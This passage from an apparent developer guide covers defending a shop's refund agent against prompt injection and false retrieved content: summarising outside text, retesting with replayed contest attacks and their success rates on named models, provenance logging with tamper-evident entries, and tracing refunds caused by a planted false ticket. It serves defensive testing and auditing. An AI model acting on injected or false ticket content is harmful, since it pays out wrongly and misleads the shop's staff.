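Some developers have a model summarise outside text before the agent reads it, hoping to remove any hidden instructions. The summary may also omit details that show whether a fact still holds. For example, "Refunds up to $200 until 30 November" can easily become "refunds up to $200". A summary of three tickets may also not record which customer made which claim.

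Yadav's results suggest how much compression can reduce accuracy. An early version of MemStrata, which merged similar facts as it stored them, correctly answered 62% of questions about unchanging project facts, compared with 86% for ordinary retrieval. The test measured the effect of merging, not cleaning, but summarizing discards detail in much the same way.

The developers can run the outdated-facts condition with and without summaries and compare how many calls the agent makes based on outdated facts. They can also use software to count how many of 100 summaries still contain the original's end date.

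Software should carry the source, version and dates in separate fields that the summarising model can't change. The agent can read official pages in full, since their exact wording matters and few people can edit them. It can read summaries of tickets and web pages, together with those fields. If an end date appears only in the body of an outside page, a separate step still has to extract it, and the value should keep the label `outside`.

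### When to run the tests again

The developers should run the whole test plan, including the adaptive attacks, on each new model. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks from the contest, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. A model's settings can also affect the results. About 30% of the replayed attacks worked on Kimi K2 when it reasoned before answering and 35% when it didn't. Some attacks failed even when replayed on the model they had originally worked on, so the developers should run each one several times before deciding that an update has stopped it.

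When a tool's schema changes, the developers should rerun every request that uses the tool. They should run all four conditions when they introduce a new encoder, a new document source or a new way of cutting pages into passages, because each of these changes what the agent reads.

Staff edit pages every day, which is too often to run the full plan each time. A nightly run of 50 requests will catch a serious break, but not a fault that affects 1 request in 100. The developers should also set aside some attacks and requests that they never use to tune the safeguards. The cloud company Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* describes a contest that likewise scored agents on unseen scenarios. Many of the contest's 1,433 winning attacks followed patterns that worked across different kinds of business, so attacks from other industries are worth including.

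### What to log for each call

When something goes wrong, staff need to work back from a refund to the text behind it. The log entry for the lamp might be:

```
call          create_refund, key "claim-2207", 5 December 14:02
query         "refund policy item arrived damaged"
documents     policy page "Refunds", version 8
              customer ticket 8841, version 1
order_id      5512                 from customer message 2
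amount        64.00                from order 5512, version 3
reason_code   DAMAGED_IN_TRANSIT   from customer message 1
limit used    100                  from policy version 8
software      model, system prompt and tool schema versions
checks        all passed
result        refund paid
```

The shop's software should write this entry, because a model's account of its own reasons may be wrong. The shop also has to keep old versions of its pages somewhere the agent can't search, so that people can still look up "version 8" a year later.

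An intruder may try to change the log, and Wang and colleagues found that few of the systems they surveyed report any protection against this. One simple protection is to store in each entry a fingerprint of the previous entry, so that a later edit causes a mismatch, and to keep a copy of the log on a system the agent can't write to. Wang and colleagues also found no benchmark that covers the whole path from source to action. The shop can run its own test by picking 20 refunds and asking someone to explain each from the log alone.

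### Tracing and reversing bad calls

Suppose staff discover that ticket 8902, about the carrier guarantee, is false. They could proceed like this:

```
1.  Remove the ticket from the index and caches, and keep a copy
    as evidence.
2.  Find every call whose log lists the ticket, or a saved note
    or summary that came from it.
3.  Send new refunds for the accounts involved to staff.
4.  Rerun each decision in the test copy without the ticket.
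        same refund       → leave it
        different result  → send it to a person
5.  Cancel or recover payments where that is possible and fair.
6.  Delete the notes and summaries, or rebuild them.
7.  Add the case to the tests.
```

Step 2 will find too many calls, since the agent may have read the ticket without relying on it. Step 4 narrows them down, but a model can give different answers to the same input, so each decision needs several reruns. The reruns should use the order and policy as they were on the day of the original decision.

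The procedure is the same for an outdated policy page, but the remedy may differ. A customer who received $150 because the shop forgot to remove an old page did nothing wrong, and the shop will probably let them keep the money. The shop should still correct its accounts and look for customers who received too little, because it owes them money.

Recovery is much easier before the shop pays a refund. The shop could hold refunds for a day if they relied on a customer's ticket, and immediately pay those that relied only on its own records. Some honest customers would wait longer, so the shop should check how many before adopting the rule. It can then rehearse the whole procedure by planting a harmless false ticket in the test copy and timing how long staff take to find every refund that depended on it. If they need more than a day, the shop should lengthen the hold.
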